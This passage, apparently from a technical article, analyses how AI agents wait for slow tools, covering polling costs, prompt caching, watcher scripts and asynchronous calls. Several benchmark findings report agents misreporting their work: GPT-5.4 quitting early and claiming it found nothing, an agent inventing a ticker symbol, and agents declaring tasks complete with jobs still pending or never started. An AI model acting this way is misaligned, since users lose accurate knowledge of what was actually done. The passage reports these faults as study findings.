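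Halfway through a command, the estimates were typically off by about a fifth of the command's total duration, compared with a third for the best predictor based on past calls. When 90% of the time had passed, the error was below 10%, compared with 80% for that predictor. The method does worst when a busy machine suddenly becomes free, because it overestimates the remaining time from the earlier, slower pace. Basing the pace on only the last few seconds corrects this within about ten seconds, though the estimate then overshoots.

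### What progress reports are worth

Liu and colleagues built all this for the servers that run the model, not for the agent. While an agent waits for a command, the server can keep the agent's prompt cache in GPU memory, but that memory is scarce and other agents need it. If the server has information about which commands are about to finish, it can keep those agents' caches and evict the rest.

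The researchers replayed recorded agent sessions on four H100 processors and measured how long the model took to produce its first token after a tool call. With progress reports, the 90th percentile of this delay (the value that only the slowest tenth exceeded) was about 21% lower than with the usual rule, which evicts the caches unused for longest. Perfect knowledge of every duration would have lowered it by between 23% and a little over 25%, depending on the memory setup. The average delay fell by only about a tenth, because most tool calls are too short for the server to evict anything. After calls of at least ten seconds, the average delay fell by about a third.

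This gain is available only to someone who runs the model servers. A slightly faster first token makes little difference for a single agent that has just waited four minutes for a build.

The reports might be worth more to the agent itself. An agent that saw "40 of 66 files compiled, about 90 seconds left" could infer that the build is healthy and that killing it would be a mistake. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the reports out of the agent's view, so their experiments don't show whether a model would use them well. A harness that passes them on should include the count as well as the estimate, since a count that hasn't risen for several minutes is a sign of a stuck build. It should also not assume the reports are accurate, because a script that leaves its slowest work until last can print "90% done" when most of the waiting is still to come.

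## Choosing how to wait

CI runs on other machines, where the harness can't watch the process or count compiled files. The agent in the pull request example therefore needs another way to learn that CI has finished, and it faces the same problem at 16:55, when it asks for a review. It can poll, checking the status at regular intervals. It can estimate how long the work will take, sleep for that long and then check. It can hold a blocking call open until the result arrives. It can start a watcher, a small script that checks the status and alerts the agent when it changes. Or it can end its turn and rely on an outside event, such as a message from the CI service, to start a new one.

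### What each method costs

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, compare polling, holding and stopping in a simple cost model. Suppose the wait lasts $T$ seconds. Let $c$ be the cost of one request to the model over its current history, including any tool call, and $h$ the extra cost of carrying the text of one more check. An agent that polls every $p$ seconds makes $n = T/p$ checks, and each check makes the later ones slightly more expensive:

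$$C_{\text{poll}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c + ih) = nc + h\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of $n$, so doubling the wait roughly quadruples it. How soon this matters depends on how much history the agent already has. If the history is 200,000 tokens long and each check adds 300, the second term exceeds the first only after about 1,300 checks. For an agent with almost no history, this happens within a few checks.

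Polling also delays the response. The event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, so on average the agent notices it $p/2$ late. Halving the interval halves this delay and doubles the number of checks.

A blocking call uses one request, $c$. It works only if $T$ is shorter than the longest wait the harness allows, $T_{\max}$. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives a foreground command two minutes by default and ten at most. At the limit, it moves most commands to the background but stops any that start with `sleep`. If an agent runs `sleep 2400` to wait for a 40-minute CI run, Claude Code will therefore stop the command before the run finishes.

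Stopping costs one request to register the wait and end the turn, and one to resume:

$$C_{\text{stop}} = 2c$$

The cost of stopping doesn't depend on $T$, so waiting three days for a person costs the same as waiting three minutes. A watcher costs the same, because its script can check as often as necessary without calling the model. Hunt and colleagues conclude that polling costs more than stopping once $T > 2p$, or from the third check onwards. For waits of a few seconds, holding the call is cheapest because it needs one request instead of two.

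Their model doesn't include a sleep of chosen length, but the same reasoning applies. If the agent sleeps for $s$ seconds and $s$ is at least $T$, it needs only one check and notices the event $s - T$ seconds late. If $s$ is less than $T$, the check is wasted and the agent has to sleep again.

### The CI run and the overnight review

The model treats $c$ as constant, but the cost of a request depends on whether the cache has expired. At the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier, a request with 200,000 tokens of history costs $0.10 before the cache expires and $1.25 after. The table applies these prices to a 40-minute CI run and to the review, which lasts from 16:55 to 09:12. It assumes one request and 300 new tokens per check, and leaves out the request that starts the wait because every method needs it.

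| Method | CI, 40 minutes | Review, 16 hours 17 minutes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll every minute | $4.12 | $169 | 30 seconds |
| Poll every 4.5 minutes | $0.91 | $25 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Poll every 30 minutes | $2.50 | $42 | 15 minutes |
| Hold one call | $1.25, if the harness allows it | Fails | Seconds |
| Watcher, or stop and be woken | $1.35 | $1.35 | Seconds |

For the review, polling every minute means 977 checks. The first term of the formula gives about $98 and the second about $72, so the growing history matters here. A watcher or a wakeup costs $1.35. This is more than the $0.20 the formula would give with a warm cache, but it still doesn't grow with the wait.

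The CI column is less one-sided, because polling every 4.5 minutes costs less than being woken. Each check renews the cache, so the agent never pays to store its history again. Polling at this interval stays cheaper for about an hour of waiting. Polling every half hour is worse than both, since the agent pays the full price each time and notices the result late. Holding the call in ten-minute pieces would cost the most, at four requests of $1.25 each.

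A single long sleep is a poor way to wait for the CI run. If the run is equally likely to take any time between 8 and 40 minutes, an agent that sleeps for 40 minutes will find it finished on the first check, but the result will have been available for 16 minutes on average. That delay could easily make the agent miss the 17:00 demonstration.

### A simulated test of the cost model

Hunt and colleagues tested their model with a simulated clock and a simulated remote job. The job took between 10 minutes and 24 hours and returned a six-character code when it finished. An attempt succeeded if the agent's final reply contained the code. They did 400 runs, using one small language model for every agent.

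The table gives the average number of tokens per task. Both forms of polling check every 15 minutes. "Naive" polling keeps the whole history, while in "stateless" polling the model sees only the current status. Corvic AI, the authors' company, built the "board" system for its own harness. An agent writes a note on a shared task board about what it is waiting for, then ends its turn. When the job finishes, a second model reads the board, finds the matching note and posts an update there, which wakes the agent.

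| Method | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive polling | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Stateless polling | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Blocking call | 288 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Watcher script | 203 | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |
| Board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 897 | 923 |

The blocking call failed from one hour upwards because the researchers assumed a 60-minute timeout, so those failures are built into the design.

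The polling figures fit the formula well. The results at 12 and 24 hours imply that $c$ is about 120 tokens and $h$ about 30, and these values predict roughly 6,040 tokens at 4 hours, close to the actual 6,169. Stateless polling, which has no $h$, used about 124 tokens per check.

The formula predicts that polling every 15 minutes will use more tokens than the board for waits longer than half an hour, but naive polling and the board used almost the same number at one hour. The formula assumes that every request uses the same number of tokens, but the board also requires a written note and a second model to read it.

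The board cost about 4.5 times as much as the plain watcher at every duration, and it woke the agent later (3.8 seconds after the job ended, compared with 1.4). Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the board is useful because agents can describe what they are waiting for in ordinary language, and people and other agents can read the record.

These ratios would be quite different for a coding agent. In the paper's best-known result, naive polling used 165 times as many tokens as the board at 24 hours, but those agents began with almost no history, so the quadratic term dominated. With 200,000 tokens of history, the same 96 checks would use about 50 times as many tokens as two requests, and the board's extra 700 tokens would hardly matter. The paper tested its authors' own system with a single model and a deliberately trivial task, and it simulated the board instead of running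 the company's real one. The test therefore supports the shape of the token-use curves but provides little evidence of how reliably an agent would wait in practice.

### Monitoring web pages

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests waiting directly. It has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar, a stock-trading app and a code-hosting site. Each site plays back scripted events while the agent watches. A typical task asks the agent to monitor a jobs page and apply if a new role mentions Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

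In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice something and tell the user. Another 42 require further action, such as opening each new message to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. Without those 20 tasks, an agent could do well by reporting success shortly before the end of every run, because the benchmark accepts a report at any time after the event.

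The researchers gave the same browser agent one of two waiting tools. The first, `sleep(time)`, pauses for as many seconds as the model chooses. The second, `wait_for(condition, timeout)`, takes a condition in plain language, such as "a new email to arrive". It saves the text of the open page and compares it with the current text once a second. When something new appears, it has the model check whether the change meets the condition. These checks run at most once every 10 seconds at first, and at most once a minute on busy pages. Because some pages don't update by themselves, the tool also reloads the page after three minutes and then at longer intervals of up to eight minutes. When the timeout expires, it does a final check of all changes.

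In the standard version, the event happens within 10 minutes. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes:

| GPT-5.4 | `sleep`, 10 minutes | `wait_for`, 10 minutes | `sleep`, 40 minutes | `wait_for`, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 100 | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 s | 51.7 s | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

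With `sleep`, quadrupling the waiting time almost exactly quadrupled the cost, as the first term of the polling formula predicts. The most expensive task cost $31.15. With `wait_for`, the median cost only doubled, although one task still cost $10.59. The difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in solved tasks is less certain, because a gap of 7 in 100 could easily arise by chance, and even the gap of 13 is borderline.

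`sleep` was so expensive because the agents polled almost continuously. In the logs, they slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. An agent that slept for four minutes at a time would have cost much less, so the benchmark measures the models' poor choice of interval as much as the tool itself. Frequent checks made GPT-5.4 react faster, by 16 seconds in the long version, but few users would find that worth $4.

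With `sleep`, GPT-5.4 also sometimes gave up early and reported that it had checked and found nothing, although the task was to keep watching. In the standard version, it kept watching to the end in 14 of the 20 tasks without an event, compared with 19 with `wait_for`. Most failures in the long version were also early exits. This behavior seems to come from training, where an agent that has checked and found nothing is normally finished. Since the model gave up less often with `wait_for`, a harness can compensate without retraining.

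On the 42 tasks that required action, however, GPT-5.4 did better with `sleep` than with `wait_for`, solving 60% against 50% in the standard version. This is probably because `wait_for` reads only the open page, while in many of these tasks the relevant text appears only inside individual messages or calendar entries. In the long version, agents with `wait_for` also missed events slightly more often than those with `sleep`.

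Two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, solved 46 to 49 tasks with either tool. With `sleep`, their median cost was about twice as high and they took about twice as long to react. GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may well choose better intervals. Maldaner and colleagues note that the event times are artificial, so an agent could not benefit from knowing, for example, that reviewers rarely reply at night. Nearly all the conditions remain true once they are met, so an agent that checks late can still detect them. Slow checking would matter much more for a brief event, such as a share price that dips for thirty seconds.

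### Predicting how long to sleep

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can learn to choose better waiting intervals, using three simulated Kubernetes commands. On average, an image update took 35 seconds, a service restart 45 and a cluster expansion 55, with individual durations varying by roughly a fifth. After starting a command, the agent could only sleep for a time of its choice or check whether the command was still pending. The prompt for each round included the previous round's command, number of checks and total time, so the agent could adjust its estimates over 12 rounds without any change to the model's weights.

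The score penalises both extra checks and oversleeping:

$$\text{score} = N e^{d/T}$$

$N$ is the number of checks, $T$ is the command's real duration, and $d$ is the delay between the command finishing and the agent finding out. The best score is 1, and higher is worse. A second check doubles the score, as does a delay of 69% of the command's duration. The score therefore favours an agent that errs toward sleeping too long and checks once.

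Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this at first, then shortened their sleeps over the rounds. GPT-5.1's sleeps were close to the right length from the start, presumably because it could already roughly estimate how long such commands take. Qwen3-Next-80B slept for 60 seconds whatever the command. Its score was still competitive because 60 seconds is just above all three averages. At the average durations, a 60-second sleep scores about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1.

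She et al. conclude that agents can learn to calibrate their waits, but the test was easy. The three averages are within 20 seconds of each other, and the prompt included an instruction to start with a cautious delay and then reduce it. The study compared the four models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them would beat a short program that averages past durations. She et al. argue that a model could do better than such a program because it can use the command to predict that a large image will take longer to download than a small one. That is plausible, but none of the three tasks tested it.

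CI runs are much less predictable. If the agent sleeps for 40 minutes and CI finishes after 8, it scores about 55. Two sleeps of 4.5 minutes would score 2.3. When durations vary this much, knowing the average helps little, and the agent should check several times, starting at the earliest plausible finish time.

### Intervals and the prompt cache

How often an agent should check also depends on how long its prompt cache lasts. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that rereading cached history accounted for up to 73% of the total cost of long sessions. Sessions with similar amounts of text differed in cost by a factor of 1.6 to 26, depending on how many tool calls they contained. So even a status check that returns a single word is expensive if the session's history is long.

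Their appendix also reproduces the instructions Claude Code gives its model for choosing an interval in `/loop`, a command that runs the same prompt repeatedly, for instance to check CI on a pull request. If the user sets no interval, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each round, and Claude Code displays it with a short reason. According to Anthropic, the model waits briefly when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is pending.

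For a five-minute cache, the instructions recommend the following:

- To follow something that changes quickly and can't notify the agent, wait 60 to 270 seconds, so that the cache stays warm.
- Avoid 300 seconds, because the cache expires just before the next check, and the agent pays the full price for a short wait.
- If there is no reason to check within five minutes, wait at least 1,200 seconds. When nothing in particular is pending, 1,200 to 1,800 seconds is the default.
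- For a CI run of about eight minutes, sleep for about 270 seconds twice instead of 60 seconds eight times.
- If the harness already tracks the work and will wake the agent, don't poll at all. Schedule one wakeup after 1,200 seconds or more, in case the notification never arrives.

The gap between 270 and 300 seconds leaves some time for the request itself. When a user schedules a task to run every five minutes, Claude Code similarly starts each run 15 seconds sooner.

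Whether 1,200 seconds is the right next step can be worked out from the prices. Let $r$ be the cost of a request with a warm cache, $w$ the cost with an expired one, and $k$ the number of requests per check. Only the first request after a long sleep finds the cache expired. Checks at an interval of $p^{*}$ seconds then cost as much per hour as checks every 270 seconds if

$$p^{*} = 270 \times \frac{w + (k-1)\,r}{k\,r}$$

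For Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues list $5.50 per million tokens for storing text in the cache and $0.22 for reading it, so an expired cache makes a request 25 times as expensive. For Opus 5, the ratio is 12.5.

| Requests per check | Break-even interval, Opus 5 | Break-even interval, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 minutes | 113 minutes |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 3 | 22 minutes | 41 minutes |

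A round of `/loop` typically takes about three requests: one to check the status, one to schedule the next wakeup and one to end the turn. The advice to wait at least 20 minutes is therefore about right for Opus 5. For Opus 5.5, checking every 20 minutes costs about twice as much per hour as checking every 4.5 minutes and finds the result later, so the agent should wait either less than 4.5 minutes or at least 40 minutes. The calculation leaves out the tokens the model writes and the text each check adds to the history. Including them would make the break-even interval somewhat shorter.

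A longer cache lifetime removes much of the problem. At Anthropic's published rates, storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, compared with 1.25 times for five minutes. For 200,000 tokens at Opus 5 prices, the difference is $0.75. With the one-hour cache, a request after a 40-minute CI run costs $0.10 instead of $1.25, so one such wait more than recovers the extra cost. OpenAI's newer models have a 30-minute cache, so an agent can check every 25 minutes at the lower cached price.

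### Watchers and notifications

Claude Code's Monitor tool, introduced in Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026), makes most of these calculations unnecessary. It runs a script in the background and adds the output to the conversation as new messages, and the model reacts to them at once. When a user starts `/loop` without an interval, the model may use Monitor instead of checking repeatedly. Monitor resembles `wait_for`, except that an ordinary script determines what counts as an event.

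For the CI run, GitHub's command-line tool already includes a suitable watcher:

```
gh pr checks 123 --watch --interval 30 > ci.log 2>&1
echo "CI watch ended with exit code $?; see ci.log"
```

This script checks pull request 123 every 30 seconds without calling the model, and prints one line at the end. It sends the status output to `ci.log` because a tool like Monitor would otherwise message the agent at every check. A 40-minute run would produce 80 messages, which would cost $8 at $0.10 each. The script prints its final line however the watch ends. If it did so only when CI passed, the agent couldn't tell a failed run from one still in progress. The watch command can exit immediately if CI hasn't registered its jobs yet, so the agent should read the log before concluding that CI failed.

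A watcher can also have a time limit. When Claude Code runs unattended, for example in the cloud, a background command gets 30 minutes by default, and the agent can request up to two hours. The default would stop this watcher ten minutes before the end of a 40-minute run. Claude Code notifies the agent when this happens, but requesting 45 minutes at the start is simpler. Local sessions that a person is using have no such limit.

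Two hours is still far too short for the review, so an unattended agent should stop and let something else wake it. Claude Code's Channels feature lets an outside service, such as CI, send a message into a session. If the reviewer's tool can't send one, the agent can schedule a check for the next morning. The time need not be exact, since Claude Code deliberately starts most recurring tasks late, by up to half the interval or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter, so that many sessions don't call the API at once. The session must also still be running when the message arrives or the timer fires, which is a separate problem for waits of hours or days.

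### Which method to use

The table assumes a long history and a five-minute cache. "Predictable" means that the agent can estimate the finishing time to within about 20%, as in the simulated Kubernetes tasks.

| Expected wait | Predictable? | Notification available? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 minutes | Either | Either | Hold a blocking call |
| 2 minutes to 1 hour | Either | Yes | Stop and be woken, with a fallback check after 20 minutes or more |
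| 2 minutes to 1 hour | Yes | No | Sleep until just after the expected finish, in steps of at most 270 seconds, then check |
| 2 minutes to 1 hour | No | No | Start a watcher script. If the check needs the model's judgement, use a tool like `wait_for`, or poll every 270 seconds |
| More than 1 hour | Either | Yes | Stop and be woken, with a fallback check at a time when an answer is likely |
| More than 1 hour | Yes | No | Stop, with one wakeup scheduled just after the expected finish |
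| More than 1 hour | No | No | Run a watcher outside the session that can start a new turn. If that isn't possible, schedule a few checks at likely times |

In the pull request example, the agent starts the watcher at 16:00 with a limit of 45 minutes. For the deployment, assumed earlier to take five minutes, a second watcher can check the version number on the test server until it changes. At 16:55 the agent asks for the review and ends its turn. A notification from the code-hosting service wakes it at 09:12, with a fallback check set for 09:30 in case that notification gets lost.

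## Doing other work while a result is pending

While a watcher monitors a CI run, the agent can work on other tasks that don't depend on the result. A task depends on a pending result if it needs a value from that result, if it touches files or records that the running job also uses, or if the agent has to read the result before deciding what to do.

### Three tasks, one agent

Suppose the agent in the pull request example also has to fix a flaky test (one that occasionally fails for no obvious reason) and write release notes that state the version on the test server. CI takes 25 minutes. This and the other durations below are invented.

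| Task | Agent's own work | Wait that follows | Needs first | Start when interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Open the pull request, 2 min | CI, 25 min | Nothing | Minute 0 |
| Bug fix | Start the deployment, 1 min | Deployment, 5 min | CI result | Minute 27 |
| Bug fix | Read the version, ask for a review, 2 min | None | Deployment | Minute 33 |
| Flaky test | Write a script that repeats the test, 3 min | 200 test runs, 10 min | Nothing | Minute 2 |
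| Flaky test | Repair the test, 6 min | None | The test runs | Minute 15 |
| Release notes | Write a draft, 8 min | None | Nothing | Minute 5 |
| Release notes | Add the version, 1 min | None | Draft and version | Minute 35 |

If the agent does the tasks one at a time and idles during every wait, it needs 63 minutes, of which 23 are work and 40 are waiting. The same steps take 36 minutes when interleaved as in the last column. No order is faster, because the chain from the pull request through CI and the deployment to the version in the notes takes 36 minutes by itself.

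A simple rule produces this order. For each step $v$, add its work $d_v$, the wait $w_v$ that follows, and the longest chain of steps that depend on it:

$$\ell(v) = d_v + w_v + \max_{u \text{ depends on } v} \ell(u)$$

The last term is zero if nothing depends on $v$. Whenever the agent is free, it starts the available step with the largest $\ell$. At minute 0, the pull request has the largest $\ell$ (36 minutes), followed by the test script (19) and the draft (9). If the agent wrote the draft before the script, it would still be repairing the test when CI finished, and the total would rise to 38 minutes unless it interrupted the repair to start the deployment.

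Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, give an upper limit on how much faster the work can get:

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{LLM}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{\max(T_{\text{LLM}}, T_{\text{cp}})}$$

$T_{\text{LLM}}$ is the time the model spends generating, $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the total time in tools, and $T_{\text{cp}}$ is the tool time along the longest chain of dependent calls. In the example, the limit is 63/30, or 2.1. The actual gain is 63/36, or 1.75, because six minutes of the agent's own work are part of the chain and can't overlap with it. For the overnight review, 23 minutes of other work would give a limit of only 1.02, so the agent should do whatever is useful and then stop.

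Working on other tasks in the same conversation usually also keeps the prompt cache warm, but the history then mixes three tasks, and the model has to keep them apart.

### How a late result reaches the model

A harness can easily run a tool in the background, but the model's interface may not allow for it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at an X-ray facility, where a measurement can take hours. In a widely used API format, every tool call should have a response before the conversation continues. If the harness sends the user's next message while a call is unanswered, the API will probably reject the request.

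Their solution is an interim reply, much like the soft timeout for shell commands. If the tool hasn't finished after a set time, the harness answers the call with a job ID, the status "executing" and a note that the final result will follow. This gives the API the reply it requires and lets the agent do other work. When the tool finishes, the harness adds a new message with the result and the same job ID, and wakes the agent if it has stopped. The existing tools need no changes. Using separate calls to start a job and check its status would require new code for each service and leave the agent to decide how often to poll.

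The harness must also choose when to deliver the result. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes three settings for voice agents. `SILENT` adds the result to the history without a response from the model, `WHEN_IDLE` waits for a pause in the conversation, and `INTERRUPT` makes the model respond at once. If a coding agent is writing release notes, news of a passed CI run could wait until it finishes the current paragraph, but a failed run should interrupt the agent when there is a demonstration at 17:00.

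Earlier systems delivered results even sooner. *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes a system that inserted a marked interrupt block into the text while the model was still generating it. If the model was writing a call, the system held the interrupt until the call was complete. When the model could not continue without a result, it wrote another marker and paused. Tasks finished 1.6 to 5.4 times faster than with blocking calls. Gim and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models to use this protocol, while GPT-4o could use it with only instructions in the prompt. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o for an event-driven voice agent with asynchronous tools.

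Other systems plan their calls before making any. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs independent calls in parallel. It was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct, the usual pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and single calls. According to Feng and colleagues, such planners depart from the standard turn-by-turn interface but still stop generating until the calls return.

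Feng and colleagues' own system, AsyncFC, answers each call immediately with a placeholder, which programmers call a future. The model can use the placeholder as an argument in its next call. For example, it can look up a company's ticker symbol and request the share price for "the result of call 1" before the symbol has arrived. A scheduler holds the second call until the first finishes. Results arrive between the model's turns, in messages that match each placeholder to its value. If the model needs to see a value before continuing, it calls a function that waits for that value.

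The scheduler also handles conflicts over shared files and records. By default, it runs all calls one at a time in the order the model wrote them, so the only gain is that the model can generate while a tool runs. If developers list what each tool reads and writes, the scheduler runs non-conflicting calls in parallel. In the coding version, a test run locks the whole project, a cautious rule that Feng and colleagues chose to keep the system simple and usable with any repository. Developers could let more calls run in parallel by specifying which files their tests use. If a call fails, the scheduler cancels every call that depends on it and reports the cancelled calls separately from the failed one.

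Placeholders suit steps that the agent would take regardless of the value. They are risky when the value should affect the decision. For example, the agent should not request a deployment with a placeholder for the CI result unless the deployment tool is set to stop if CI fails.

### What happens when the model has to keep track

The first benchmark results for this kind of work were poor. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean et al., 2025) tested a GPT-4o agent on long planning tasks in a simulated kitchen. The agent solved 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones, where it had to account for delays and overlapping work. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty unrelated to waiting.

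In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real function calls and gave agents several tasks at once. They took 358 tasks from two existing tool-use benchmarks, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them so that later calls needed the output of earlier ones, and corrected the rewritten tasks by hand. They combined the tasks into 712 episodes, 252 with two tasks and 460 with three. The agent makes one call per round. The environment replies that the function is still running and delivers the result a round later, labelled with the task and the original call. In the meantime, the agent can work on another task.

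The table shows how four of the 19 models performed when results arrived one round late. The tool and argument columns are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra items. The other columns are percentages.

| Model | Right tool | Right arguments | Sub-tasks completed | Whole episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 67.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 31.3 |
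| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.1 | 75.3 | 56.2 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 43.7 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

The completion rate is lower for whole episodes than for sub-tasks mostly because completing an episode requires completing every sub-task in it. If GPT-4.1 completed each sub-task with a probability of 67%, independently of the others, it would complete about 36% of the episodes, slightly below its actual score.

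Isolating the effect of delay requires running the same episodes with immediate results too. Shi and colleagues did this for a range of models and found losses of varying size. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop in sub-tasks completed among the closed models, and Qwen3-8B had the largest among the open ones. The paper's detailed table of scores with immediate results covers only four models. Combining scores across categories, Qwen2.5-72B completed 39.6% of episodes with immediate results and 31.0% with results one round late. The other three models, all weaker, lost more than half their score. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 13.1% to 6.0%.

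Lengthening the delay from one round to two lowered GPT-4.1's score from 38.1% to 26.4% and DeepSeek's from 28.9% to 14.6%, but raised Qwen-Max's from 25.6% to 30.8%. GPT-4.1 also did slightly worse when the delay varied randomly between zero and one round than when it was always one round. Longer delays usually lower scores, but the results are too inconsistent to predict by how much.

Frequent switching did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues measured the longest run of consecutive rounds that an agent spent on the same task. Some small models had short runs, which means they switched often, but they still completed few episodes. DeepSeek stayed with a task for longer and did comparatively well. In the example with three tasks, the agent saves time only if it switches to a step that is ready and returns when the result it needs has arrived. Switching to the wrong step saves no time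 and gives the model another chance to lose track of what it was doing.

### Are current models already asynchronous?

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) is much more optimistic, arguing that modern models can already handle concurrent sub-tasks and react to new input without special training. Its system runs several copies of a model side by side. Each copy writes to its own block of memory and can read the others' blocks while they are still being written, so one copy can reason about a problem while another summarises the progress for the user.

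The experiments used Qwen models and covered questions that changed while the model was reasoning, live video, the video game Doom, and logs from running software. On two video benchmarks, the untrained agents did better than Mage-VL, a model trained for streaming video. In Doom, the agents reacted much faster than an ordinary agent with the same model and kept the benefit of reasoning.

The log task is the closest to a coding agent's work. An ordinary agent that read each log to the end identified the problem in 21 of 34 cases. The asynchronous agent identified it in 19, using less than half as many passes through the model and seeing only 55% of the events on average. An ordinary agent that was allowed to answer early identified it in 16. With 34 cases, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Without a paragraph in the prompt telling it to consider only resource problems,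 the model focused on unrelated details, fell behind the log, and scored below 10%.

None of these tests involves several tasks with tool results pending, which is where the models in *AsyncTool* failed. The harness differs too:

| | *AsyncTool* | *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* | AsyncFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Two or three unrelated tasks with late tool results | Mostly one task whose input keeps changing | One or two tasks with slow tools |
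| What keeps track of pending work | The model, in one conversation | Code that a developer wrote for each application | The scheduler |
| How the agent can wait | No waiting action in the sample prompt | The code pauses a copy until an event | A function that waits for a value |
| Main measure | Every sub-task correct | Mostly accuracy and speed of reaction | Accuracy and total time, compared with blocking calls |
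| Models | Mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Qwen 3.5 to 3.8 | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol |

AsyncFC helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because Feng and colleagues also used GPT-4o and one of the two benchmarks that *AsyncTool* draws on. On 150 tasks from that benchmark, with five seconds added to every call, GPT-4o scored 68.0% with blocking calls and 69.3% with placeholders. On 31 pairs of web-search tasks, the scores were 54.8% and 53.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 79.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with ordinary calls and 79.3% with placeholders, and it finished 1.4 times faster with placeholders. These samples, especially the paired tasks, are too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but the scores did not come close to halving, as those of weaker models did in *AsyncTool*.

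Part of the loss in *AsyncTool* may come from its rules. The sample prompt requires exactly one call per round until everything is complete. With two tasks and a delay of two rounds, an agent that has made one call for each task has nothing useful to do in the third round but must still make a call. Unfamiliarity probably also contributes, since adding a single successful example to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 1.3% to 6.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 31.0% to 34.6%.

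*Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (Cao, 2026), which proposes a design but reports no experiments, distinguishes when a tool runs from how the model represents what it is still waiting for. That distinction fits these results. All three harnesses let work continue during a wait, but only *AsyncTool* requires the model to reconstruct what is pending from the conversation. The claim that current models need no special training is therefore plausible when code tracks the dependencies. It remains untested for models that must track them on their own, because nobody has published *AsyncTool* scores for the newest models. Until someone does, developers should keep the list of pending jobs in the harness and give the agent an explicit way to wait.

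### Faults to look for

**Inventing a result.** In one *AsyncTool* episode, the agent had to look up the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech and then buy shares. Before the symbol arrived, it requested the price of "ATGL", but the correct symbol was "ALPH". If the agent had continued, it could have bought shares in the wrong company. A harness can detect invented identifiers by checking whether each ticker symbol, commit hash or job ID in a call appears earlier in the history.

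An agent can also act before a result arrives without inventing one, for instance by treating the interim reply as a success and deploying while CI is still running. The status should therefore be unambiguous, and the deployment tool should check CI itself. Google Cloud recommends blocking calls for payments, bookings and other irreversible actions, but its introductory example books a flight with a non-blocking call. Non-blocking is also the default, so a developer who forgets the setting gets the riskier behaviour.

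**Forgetting a job.** In another episode, the agent finished two tasks and announced that everything was complete without starting the third. Shi and colleagues saw this mostly in smaller models, and more often with three tasks than with two. In their example of a correct run, the agent declares the work complete while its share purchase is still pending. This milder form of the problem passes the benchmark, but a user would want to know whether the purchase went through. When an agent tries to end its turn, the harness can compare its list of open jobs with the final message and tell the agent about any that the message omits.

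**An agent may attribute a result to the wrong task.** If it has two pull requests open and receives a message that says only "CI passed", it may deploy the wrong one. The message should include the job ID, the pull request and the commit. The commit matters even with a single pull request, because the agent may have pushed a newer version while the old one was in CI. Du and colleagues also recommend that the harness deliver a result only to the run that started the job, so that it doesn't turn up in an unrelated conversation. *AsyncTool* labels its late results, but agents still mixed up tasks. One treated a command to change folders as part of a share purchase.

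**Starting the same job twice.** Google Cloud warns that a model occasionally repeats a call while the first is still running, and suggests that the application ignore the duplicate. Du and colleagues recommend that, when a reply is missing, the harness check the first job's status with the service before submitting a second.

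## Acting while the world keeps moving

During a CI run or an overnight review, the agent has far more time to think than it needs. Suppose instead that the test server starts returning errors at 16:57, three minutes before the demonstration. The agent can restore the previous version immediately. It could probably find a better repair by studying the logs for several minutes, but by then the demonstration would have started on a broken server.

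*The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents in real-time games, calls the time from an observation to the moment the resulting action takes effect the "action age". Longer reasoning usually improves the choice, but it also makes the observation behind it older. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, put this into the reward:

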